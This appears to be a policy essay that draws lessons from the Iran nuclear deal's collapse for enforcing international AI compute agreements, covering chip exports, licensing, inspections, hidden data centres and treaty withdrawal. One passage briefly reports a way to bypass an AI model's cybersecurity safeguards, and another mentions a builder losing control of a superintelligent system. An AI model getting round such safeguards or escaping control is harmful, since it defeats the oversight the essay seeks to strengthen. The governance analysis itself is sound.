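| The punishment doubles, but trust falls | 0.9 | 0.7 | 200 | 40 | No |

The last row illustrates what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. In his book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, he argues that when a government makes its threats more severe and believable, it also weakens its promise to hold back. New sanctions laws and troops near the border make punishment easier to carry out, whether or not the other side complies.

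Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme as a case in which assurance worked. The formula suggests how deterrence fell when that assurance later failed. Suppose that American sanctions account for 80 of the 100 points of punishment, and UN and European sanctions for the other 20. While Iran trusted that compliance would keep all of them away, deterrence was 0.9 × 100, or 90. Once the American sanctions returned, Iran faced them whether it complied or not, so they no longer deterred violations. That left only the threat of UN and European sanctions, worth 0.9 × 20, or 18.

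This helps explain why Iran kept to its uranium limits in 2017 but broke them in 2019. It may also explain why Iran waited a year. As long as Iranian leaders thought they might regain some trade through Europe by waiting, compliance still had some value.

The model leaves out much, including Iran's wish to gain leverage for later talks. It also only partly fits the strikes of June 2025. Iran was far outside the deal's limits by then, so it was not being punished for complying. But the strikes came during talks on a new agreement, which gave Iranian leaders reason to doubt that negotiating would keep them safe.

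### Promises that bind no one later

Assurance depends on whether a government will keep its word, which it sometimes cannot prove. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem. Two governments that both prefer a deal to a conflict may still fail to reach a deal, because each knows that the other may later gain the power or the motive to break it. Even if both governments are sincere, a later leader may break the promise.

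This kind of problem arose when Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave the deal a second time, which Biden could not give. Manara Magazine (2026) applies Fearon's theory to Iran and argues that the value of any American assurance "collapses" after the exit of 2018. That overstates the damage, because Iran returned to talks in 2021 and accepted a memorandum in June 2026. But Iran did change its terms, since the memorandum gave it sanctions relief before any nuclear step.

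Iran also had a commitment problem. It could promise never to seek a bomb, but once the main limits expired, it could have expanded its enrichment industry quickly. In Fearon's theory, a government whose rival will grow stronger has a reason to act early, even if the rival is behaving well at the time. Israeli and American opponents of the deal made a similar argument about its expiry dates.

### Comparing the explanations

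Politicians and analysts have blamed the breakdown on weak limits, expiry dates, an all-or-nothing penalty, American domestic politics and Iran's intentions. The breakdown happened in several stages, and each of these causes may have mattered much more at some stages than at others.

| Explanation | American exit, 2018 | Iran's breaches, from 2019 | Snapback, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak limits | Some effect, as a reason for opposing the deal | Little, since Iran broke the limits it had | Little |
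| Expiry dates | Some effect, as one of Trump's objections | Little | Strong effect on the timing |
| All-or-nothing penalty | None, since it applied only to Iran | Some effect, since small breaches seemed safe | Some effect, since the E3 had no milder option |
| American domestic politics | Strong effect | Strong effect, through the lost relief | Some effect, through the failed talks |
| Iranian intent | Little, since Iran was within its uranium limits | Some effect, mainly on the later and larger steps | Some effect, since Iran did not account for its uranium |

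The argument that the deal's limits were too weak is stronger as a point about politics than about cheating. Inspectors could measure the uranium, and Iran stayed within the ceiling until it lost its sanctions relief. But the deal left out the missiles and armed groups that many of its opponents cared about most. Chayes and Chayes argue that when an agreement has constant trouble with compliance, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of those living under it. Stricter limits would have required more of Iran, however, and by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues they would have needed a larger reward or a heavier penalty to hold.

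The expiry dates explain the timing of the snapback well, but they are less convincing as the cause of the American exit, because in 2018 the main enrichment limits still had seven to 13 years to run. A government worried only about expiry could have used some of that time to negotiate an extension.

The all-or-nothing penalty resembles a "grim" strategy in game theory, in which any violation ends cooperation for good. Restored UN sanctions likewise have no end date. In the model of Downs and colleagues, this punishment supports the deepest agreements because each side is certain that the other will carry it out. In practice, the E3 hesitated for six years. A penalty of 100 imposed one time in five deters no more than a penalty of 20 imposed every time. Milder penalties might therefore have discouraged Iran's early, small breaches, but they would not have affected the American exit, which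 came first.

Iran's intentions are the hardest to judge. Tabaar describes its aim as becoming a "nuclear threshold state", able to build a bomb without having built one. A government with that aim could sensibly comply with the deal, benefit from sanctions relief and wait for the limits to expire. Two years of compliance are therefore evidence against the claim that Iran was always going to break the deal, but Iran could still have wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

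Iranian leaders also disagreed with one another. President Hassan Rouhani and his allies hoped to use the nuclear programme to improve relations with the United States. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei doubted from the start that Washington would keep its side of the deal, and said in 2025 that he had wanted a shorter term than ten years. Rouhani's camp accuses hardliners of sabotaging the deal with provocative missile tests and of obstructing the talks under Biden. It puts the cost at $1 trillion.

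The American exit strengthened the hardliners' argument. Tabaar reports that Khamenei felt vindicated, and that public debate in Iran shifted from why the country would need a bomb to why it had not built one. Iran's intent was therefore partly a result of the breakdown, so it explains how the breakdown began less well than it explains why Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent and why the deal became so difficult to repair.

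American domestic politics was most likely the first cause. If a president who supported the deal had taken office in 2017, the waivers would probably have continued. Iran had shown no sign of giving up its oil revenue to enrich more uranium. Chayes and Chayes think that long negotiation within a government, and with its legislature, builds an agreement that later officials will want to keep. They would say the Iran deal lacked this support in the United States, since the Obama administration never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty.

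Ratification would not have reliably kept the United States in the deal, since it also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had ratified. Domestic politics explains why an American president wanted to leave in 2018, and the lack of a penalty explains why he could do so with few consequences. After that, Iran had no assurance that compliance would spare it sanctions, so the threat of snapback could not hold it to the deal's limits.

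## What could an AI agreement offer and take back?

Governments that want other states to limit AI development could offer them advanced chips, cloud computing, leading AI models or market access. A supplier can switch off cloud computing or a hosted model within a day, but it cannot take back chips it has delivered or a model the receiver has copied. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence, but these need years of development. These rewards suit countries that depend on foreign suppliers and would give little leverage over the United States or China.

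### What a supplier could withdraw

Iran's sanctions waivers could end in a day, but the oil revenue it had already earned could not be taken back. The table shows which benefits of an AI agreement could be taken back. Its delivery times are rough estimates.

| Reward | Time to deliver | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What the receiver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI chips | Months | Only future deliveries | The delivered chips, until they are obsolete |
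| Chips that need renewed licences | Months, once such chips exist | Yes, by refusing renewal | The work left on the current licence, and any models already trained |
| Cloud computing | Days | Yes, at once | Any models and results already downloaded |
| A model on the supplier's computers | Hours | Yes, at once | Past answers |
| A copy of the model | Hours | No | The model |
| Market access | Months or years | Yes, by changing trade rules | Past earnings |

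### Delivered chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a country that cannot make or buy them cannot train one. The United States has already used these chips as a reward in the Gulf. It agreed an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025, and that autumn it licensed the export of several billion dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker. The licences came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

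In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce allowed two Gulf companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* required them to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that this was enough chips to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. But G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years.

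In July 2026, Washington moved the UAE into its most favoured group for exports. Approved firms, including G42, could import advanced chips without a licence for each purchase, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's efforts to safeguard technology, Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. The change also lifted restrictions on shipments for missile-related uses, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

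When each shipment needed a licence, the United States could respond to a problem by refusing the next licence. It gave up most of that leverage about nine months after the first approvals. It could still revoke the UAE's status, but that would disrupt much more than AI and would not recover the chips already delivered.

### Chips that need renewed permission

A technique called offline licensing might make chip deliveries reversible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its owner gets a new licence.

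Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a simple version that uses firmware, the software built into a device. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the technique does not need a constant internet connection, and suggest that an authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence if someone moved the chip to a banned country. They also warn that users might forge licences, and that hardware locks would be more secure than firmware but take longer to build.

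The hardware for governing AI compute is not ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips able to securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to come into widespread use.

American legislation is more modest. To stop smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to tell whether a chip has gone somewhere it should not. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A House committee had passed a version in March by 42 votes to none. That version did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's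 *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026).

Inspections of the buyer's site could satisfy the March version of the Chip Security Act instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, so a buyer who knew the schedule could move chips beforehand. The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. A working tracker would reveal that a chip had been diverted but would not stop it from running.

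Offline licensing would also resemble the renewable six-month relief that Iran turned down in 2015, according to Mohammad Javad Zarif. Whoever issues the licences could stop a country's computing by not renewing them, without alleging any breach. An agreement could reduce this risk by making renewal automatic unless several governments voted to refuse it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring tool that can also enforce rules.

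### Cloud computing, models and markets

A cloud-computing customer rents chips that stay in the provider's data centre. The provider can end access at once, and the customer keeps only what it has already downloaded. Ansari notes that providers' billing records also already show the types of chip and hours of use. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though no one has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

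Suppliers would have to coordinate, because a customer that one provider refuses may go to another. They would also have to treat chips and cloud access together. On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

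Access to a finished model can disappear just as quickly. On 12 June 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic cut off all customers from both models instead of sorting them by nationality, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

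Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the government lifted the order about three weeks later, after reviewing Fable 5. Anthropic had added a filter to block attempts to exploit the weakness (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The episode suggests that hosted access is the easiest reward to withdraw and restore. But foreign customers lost access because of a flaw in the product, though they had broken no rule. A government that had accepted limits on its own AI in return for this access would have had good reason to complain.

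Such a government would be safer with its own copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes two ways for allied states to share a model they train together. Users could reach it through a central service, or the group could transfer it to a licensed body in each country. A transfer protects the receiver from a sudden cut-off but ends the supplier's control. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run and modify it without the original provider (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

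Market access would reward a country's companies instead of giving the country technology. For example, members of an agreement might buy AI services only from states that accepted inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) reviews proposals that use trade this way and suggests that other states would have a strong incentive to join if the United States and China both took part. But the reward would mean less to a country with few AI companies, because it would have little to sell.

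As with Iran's sanctions relief, the easier these rewards are to withdraw, the less a recipient can safely rely on them.

### Lessons that AI researchers have drawn from Iran

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the Iran deal introduced few new monitoring methods. Inspectors mostly used standard methods more often or at more kinds of site, such as uranium mines. Baker identified one new measure, the procurement channel.

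A similar channel might work better for AI chips than it did for nuclear equipment, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. If every legal sale went through one channel, inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they found. Smuggling would still be a problem. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up.

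Baker points out that uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, but that AI has no obvious equivalent.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) discussed Iran in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of five international arrangements. They concluded that agreements attract members by sharing benefits, as the IAEA does when it helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully. They wrote that the Iran deal "did not fully dissolve" and that efforts to bring the United States back were continuing, but the snapback came a year later. Sharing benefits may still attract members, but Iran's experience shows that benefits may not keep a country compliant if the supplier withdraws them for reasons other than a breach. The study left how to respond to breaches for future research.

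### What inspectors could check

The IAEA could confirm Iran's first steps by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. AI inspectors would have the harder task of determining whether known data centres are doing only what their owners declare and whether anyone has hidden others.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

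| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features exist, but hard security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | Needs development |
| Sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted computers rerun samples of the work | Needs development |
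| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Already in use for other treaties |

They warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers depend on people, and it is uncertain how well they would work, because staff may be too loyal or too frightened to cooperate. An agreement made today would therefore rely heavily on inspectors' visits and human sources.

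Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals and concluded that hidden data centres are the weakest point. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see, but a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

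If a government actively concealed a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. A rough calculation shows what such a site could do. The time needed for a training run is

t = F / (N × s × u)

where F is the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the run achieves. The table assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40 percent of this. The limits are ones that Koopmanschap and Barten found in existing proposals.

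| Training banned above | Time to reach the limit with 10,000 hidden chips | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 290 days |

These times are the closest AI equivalent to Iran's breakout time. Inspectors might have months or years to find a secret site if the limit were 10²⁷, but days at most if it were 10²⁴. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so the limit would have to fall over time and inspectors would have less time to find a site.

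### An example of staged release

Suppose a country has no leading AI companies, owns a few small data centres and wants 60,000 advanced chips. It agrees not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The supplying governments could release the chips in four batches.

| Stage | What the country does first | What inspectors confirm | Chips released | Chips still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
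| 1 | Registers its data centres and chips | The chips match the register, and searches find no other large sites | 5,000 | 55,000 |
| 2 | Reports its large training runs for six months | The first batch is in place, and the reports match power use | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | Installs sensors and admits inspectors at short notice | The sensors work, and all 15,000 chips are in place | 15,000 | 30,000 |
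| 4 | Complies for another year | No chips are missing, and no run has exceeded the limit | 30,000 | None |

Registration comes first because many other checks may depend on knowing where the chips are, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues. The country also gives up much less by registering than Iran gave up in its first steps. If the suppliers broke their promise after stage 1, the country would have revealed the location of its data centres but lost no computing capacity.

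A country would have more to lose once it started building. If it prepared power and buildings for 100,000 chips and received 35,000, about two-thirds of the space would be empty. The suppliers could offer some assurance by issuing each export licence in advance, to take effect when the inspectors reported success. Resolution 2231 ended the UN sanctions on Iran in the same way.

The batches grow to keep giving the country a good reason to continue. After the third batch, it still expects as many chips as it has received, but after the fourth it has nothing left to wait for, much like Iran once its main sanctions relief had arrived. Some leverage would return over time, because chips lose value as better ones appear and the country would eventually want replacements.

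Renewable licences would add more, but only if they were short. By the same formula, 5,000 H100s would take 58 days to complete 10²⁵ operations, while 60,000 would take less than five. If the suppliers decided against renewal just after a 30-day licence on all 60,000 chips began, the country could still complete a run about six times the limit before the licence expired. The suppliers would have to shorten the licences with each batch, so the country would depend more on the suppliers as it received more chips.

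### Countries that supply themselves

Iran was one sanctioned state, and the governments negotiating with it controlled much of what it wanted. The leading AI powers are in a different position. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, according to figures Gomes cites. No group of outsiders could offer the United States a comparable reward. It does rely on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, but Taiwan and the Netherlands are its partners and would be unlikely to deny it access.

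China still lags in advanced chips, but access to them may be a weaker incentive than that suggests. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. Later rules limited sales to half the number shipped to American customers and required testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Ten Chinese companies received approval to buy up to 75,000 chips each. They then held off buying, on guidance from Beijing, which reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips passed through American territory (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*).

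By November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that China wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. If China was this wary of ordinary chips, it would probably be even warier of chips that a foreign authority could switch off.

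Suppliers also lose sales when they withhold chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to Chinese customers in a single quarter, and in 2025 it led successful lobbying against a bill that would have put American buyers first. By contrast, American companies had little trade with Iran to lose when sanctions returned in 2018.

An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to rest mainly on each side's restraint. Each would limit its own training because inspectors confirmed that the other was doing the same. Either could withdraw the benefit of its restraint by resuming training, and it would still have all its chips, factories and engineers.

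## How could an AI agreement respond to a breach by a great power?

If the United States or China broke an agreement to limit AI, no one could cut it off from computing power the way Washington cut Iran off from oil buyers and banks. An ordinary vote on a response would probably fail, because the accused country could veto it. A reversed vote like the snapback would remove that veto, but it would take weeks and lead only to sanctions. Chips that governments could switch off would allow a response within days or hours, but the technology is not ready, and each power would give its rival a means of attack. A 2025 draft treaty leaves the final decision to each country, which may use force as a last resort.

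### Ordinary and reversed votes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern it by consensus.

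The draft does not exclude an accused member from the Council's votes. If China complained about an American training run, the United States could block a finding against itself, as Iran could in the Joint Commission. The draft gives the two powers this ability to block findings because no agreement would work without them.

The snapback's reversed vote would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the United States and China had limited their AI training and lifted tariffs and export controls on each other, with a council of 15 countries overseeing the deal under the snapback's rules. If the United States reported a Chinese breach, the old restrictions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. The United States could veto that vote, so China could not stop the restrictions from returning.

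But the United States can restore its own tariffs and export controls without any vote, just as it restored sanctions on Iran in 2018. The reversed vote would only add a duty on other countries to join in. China's partners could deny that this duty exists, as Russia and China have done over Iran since September 2025. Either power could also use the rule to end the agreement at any time by alleging a breach.

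The MIRI draft makes better use of the same idea by applying it to approving training runs instead of punishing breaches. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, so either side can prevent it from starting. This works well while both governments obey the inspectors, but it cannot stop a government that openly ignores them.

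### How much time a response would have

The Iran deal's complaint procedure and snapback together took up to 65 days, compared with a breakout time of about a year. An AI agreement would probably have less time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI on how fast companies can build the largest data centres. The fastest project so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. Finke uses these figures to decide how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement. They also suggest how long a country with chips but no data centre to run them in would need before it could start training.

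A great power already has data centres, so it would need time only for the training run. The table applies the earlier formula for training time to one million H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed.

| Situation | Time needed | Time left after a 65-day procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Iran makes material for one bomb, under the deal's limits | About 365 days | 300 days |
| A country builds a large data centre at the fastest speed so far | About 120 days | 55 days, plus the time to train a model |
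| A great power completes a run of 10²⁷ operations on existing chips | 29 days | None, since the run ends 36 days earlier |
| A great power completes a run of 10²⁶ operations on existing chips | 3 days | None, since the run ends 62 days earlier |

Sanctions would be too slow in the last two cases even if governments imposed them on the first day. Iran's oil exports took most of a year to fall by half after the United States left the deal. Sanctions could punish a country for a large training run and perhaps discourage the next one, but they could not stop a run already under way.

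These figures might understate how long governments have, because a run that exceeds a limit does not necessarily produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling slightly below the scale of models that were close to the most advanced in August 2025, to leave a safety margin. But that margin would shrink, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, a model that takes 29 days to train today would take about ten days next year and three the year after, on the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a control stops working for this reason its "enforcement breaking point".

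### Halting each other's chips

Some researchers have proposed letting governments stop one another's AI chips directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew an operating licence. A narrower veto could cover only new kinds of training run or much larger uses of existing models. It would leave ordinary services running but would be harder to build, because the chips would have to detect what kind of work they were doing.

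The licences would have to last less than three days to stop a million chips from completing a run of 10²⁶ operations. Hospitals and banks that used those chips would then need a rival government's consent several times a week. In a military crisis, that government could refuse consent for reasons unrelated to AI.

The accused country could answer by halting the other side's chips, and fear of this retaliation might discourage misuse. But the United States has about five times as much large-scale AI computing as China, so it would lose more in a mutual shutdown. A country with a secret stock of unlicensed chips might even gain from one. Both powers would therefore have reason to hide chips before signing, which is what inspectors would find hardest to detect.

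Sharing control among several governments would make a wrongful halt less likely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces rules on the chip's use. Anyone from its owner to a quorum of states could set those rules.

The size of the quorum matters a great deal. Suppose five governments share control and each judges independently, with an 80 percent chance of recognising a real breach and a 10 percent chance of seeing one where none exists. These numbers are invented.

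| Governments needed for a halt | Chance of halting a country that cheats | Chance of halting a country that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% |
| Three of the five | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

By the earlier deterrence formula, the best rule is the one with the widest gap between the last two columns, which on these numbers is requiring a majority. Letting any one government act, which is close to how the snapback works, punishes too many innocent countries, and requiring consensus lets most cheaters escape.

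But real governments do not judge independently. If three of the five were close allies who always voted together, they would halt a compliant country 10 percent of the time. The United States and China would therefore argue as much over who held the votes as over how many a halt required.

The hardware could also act without a vote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests designing large clusters to shut themselves down when they pass a set threshold. Governments could then not delay for six years, as the E3 did with Iran, but a faulty meter could stop lawful work. Either design would need years of further development, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. A weakness in the lock could let a country evade the limit, or let a hacker switch off someone else's data centres.

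### The draft treaty beside the Iran deal

Scher and colleagues mention "mutual killswitches" and shared licences as options but leave them out of their draft agreement, which relies on inspections, sanctions and, in the end, force.

| Subject | Iran deal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a complaint | The Joint Commission has 15 days to resolve it | The accused country acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains itself within five days (Article XI) |
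| Access to a suspect site | Up to 24 days, on five votes out of eight | 24 hours, once the United States and China both approve (Article X) |
| Penalties | All the lifted UN sanctions at once | More monitoring, loss of AI hardware, sanctions or "Protective Actions" (Articles XI and XII) |
| Leaving | No rules | 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters (Article XV) |
| Duration | Resolution 2231 expires after ten years | Unlimited (Article XV) |

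Article XI starts much faster than the Iran procedure. It allows five days for a reply, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, which has no deadline. The Council can choose from several penalties, so it could respond to a small breach with extra monitoring instead of ending the agreement. But it needs consensus, so it could use these milder penalties against other members but not against the United States or China.

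The inspections in Article X have the same gap, because either power could refuse to approve an inspection of its own site. Officials could watch a suspect site and search vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before access, which would make it hard to remove thousands of chips. The draft is quicker than the Iran deal but weaker against its two most important members, since the other participants in the Iran deal could outvote Iran on access.

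Article XII avoids the deadlock by letting a country act alone. If the country has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It should try sanctions and similar measures first, except in an emergency. It must publish a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to retaliate.

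The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. The complaining country therefore judges its own case, as under the Iran deal, and could respond with an air strike.

This might deter a small country, but it would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear-armed power. The United States or China would probably break the promise not to retaliate if its own soil were attacked. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran's uranium went missing after those strikes, and copies of a model stored elsewhere could similarly survive an attack on a data centre.

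MIRI's own researchers see danger in relying on such threats. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a world in which countries hold back AI development by threatening sabotage with one in which they jointly build the ability to halt it. They rate the risk of war as high in the first and low in the second. They add that sabotage threats work only while each country can see and reach its rivals' projects, which may not last.

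Governments might also lack the will to carry out a threat. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible for a clear and dangerous violation. But the E3 were worried about Iran's programme and still let small breaches grow for years.

### Rules for leaving

Leaving would be much harder under Article XV of the MIRI draft than it was under the Iran deal. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves or disable them. A "large" cluster is any with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, so the United States would have to give up nearly all its AI data centres. After leaving, it could still face protective actions.

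No one could force a great power to surrender its chips when it gave notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. A rule requiring surrender could still give other countries warning, since a country that gave notice but kept its chips would reveal its intentions months before it was free to use them.

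Finke would make leaving easier by requiring only four months' notice, a shorter period than in roughly 70 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. If it finishes in four months, members who had to give 12 months' notice would remain bound for another eight while it trained its models. If there were no such outsider, Finke would have no withdrawal clause.

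The proposal with a short notice period protects a member that fears an outside rival, while the one with a long period protects the members that a departing power leaves behind. The MIRI draft can use a long period only because it assumes that its coalition would stop any outsider from catching up.

Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so the main penalty for a violation is a damaged reputation. The American exit from the Iran deal suggests this would be a weak deterrent, since other governments still negotiated with Washington afterwards.

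### Whether shared fear would be enough

An agreement would need less enforcement if neither power wanted to break it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this could be true of an agreement on superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race for it usually assume, a race would be disastrous even for the leader. A rival might attack before the project was finished, the builder might lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own country's democracy.

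Some researchers conclude that the AI race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to cooperate too. It would then differ from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

In their numerical example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their description of the game implies that it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the rival is holding back. Restraint is then worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better if

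10q > 1 + q

which means that q must be above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. A state could have serious doubts about its rival and still prefer to hold back. Inspections would not need to be perfect, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If leaders valued winning the race at 9 instead, they would hold back only when q was above 50 percent. If they valued it at 12, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

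Leaders can disagree about an agreement's value, and a country can change leaders. Barack Obama and Donald Trump had the same inspection reports on Iran but judged the deal very differently. An AI agreement that depended on shared fear could end the same way if a country elected a president who thought the AI race was winnable.

Fear of catastrophe would also do little to deter small breaches. A country that trained a model slightly above the limit would not expect a war over it, just as Iran did not expect a full snapback when it first exceeded its uranium ceiling. Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive about the largest violations, where they doubt that any realistic penalty could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. In those cases, inspections that reassure each side may help more than heavier punishments.

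### Alternatives to the weak points of the Iran deal

The Iran deal had six weaknesses that an AI agreement could try to avoid, each at some cost.

| Weak point | Alternative | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No arbiter | Technical experts decide within five days whether a breach occurred | Outsiders see inside secret data centres |
| One size of penalty | A schedule of penalties, agreed in advance | A rich country may treat small penalties as a fee |
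| No remedy for the complying side | If one side exceeds the limit, the other may match it | Both sides end up with riskier systems |
| Free exit | A leaving country forfeits chips it has placed abroad | Fewer countries join |
| Fixed expiry | Limits last until the parties agree that certain conditions are met | One party can block any relaxation |
| Monitors open to veto | The inspectors' mandate and budget last as long as the limits | Poor inspectors are hard to replace |

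The experts would decide only the facts, such as how many operations a run had used, and leave the response to governments. This might have prevented much of the argument over who was in breach of the Iran deal. Five days would be quick enough for a month-long run but too slow for a three-day one.

The penalties would have to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose a country hides some chips and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding them. If it loses only the hidden chips, cheating costs it almost nothing. To remove the expected gain, it must also lose one declared chip for each hidden one that inspectors find. If the chance of discovery is only 20 percent, it must lose four. In general, where p is the chance of discovery, the number of extra chips is

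(1 − p) / p

Poor inspections therefore require penalties that a great power would be unlikely to accept.
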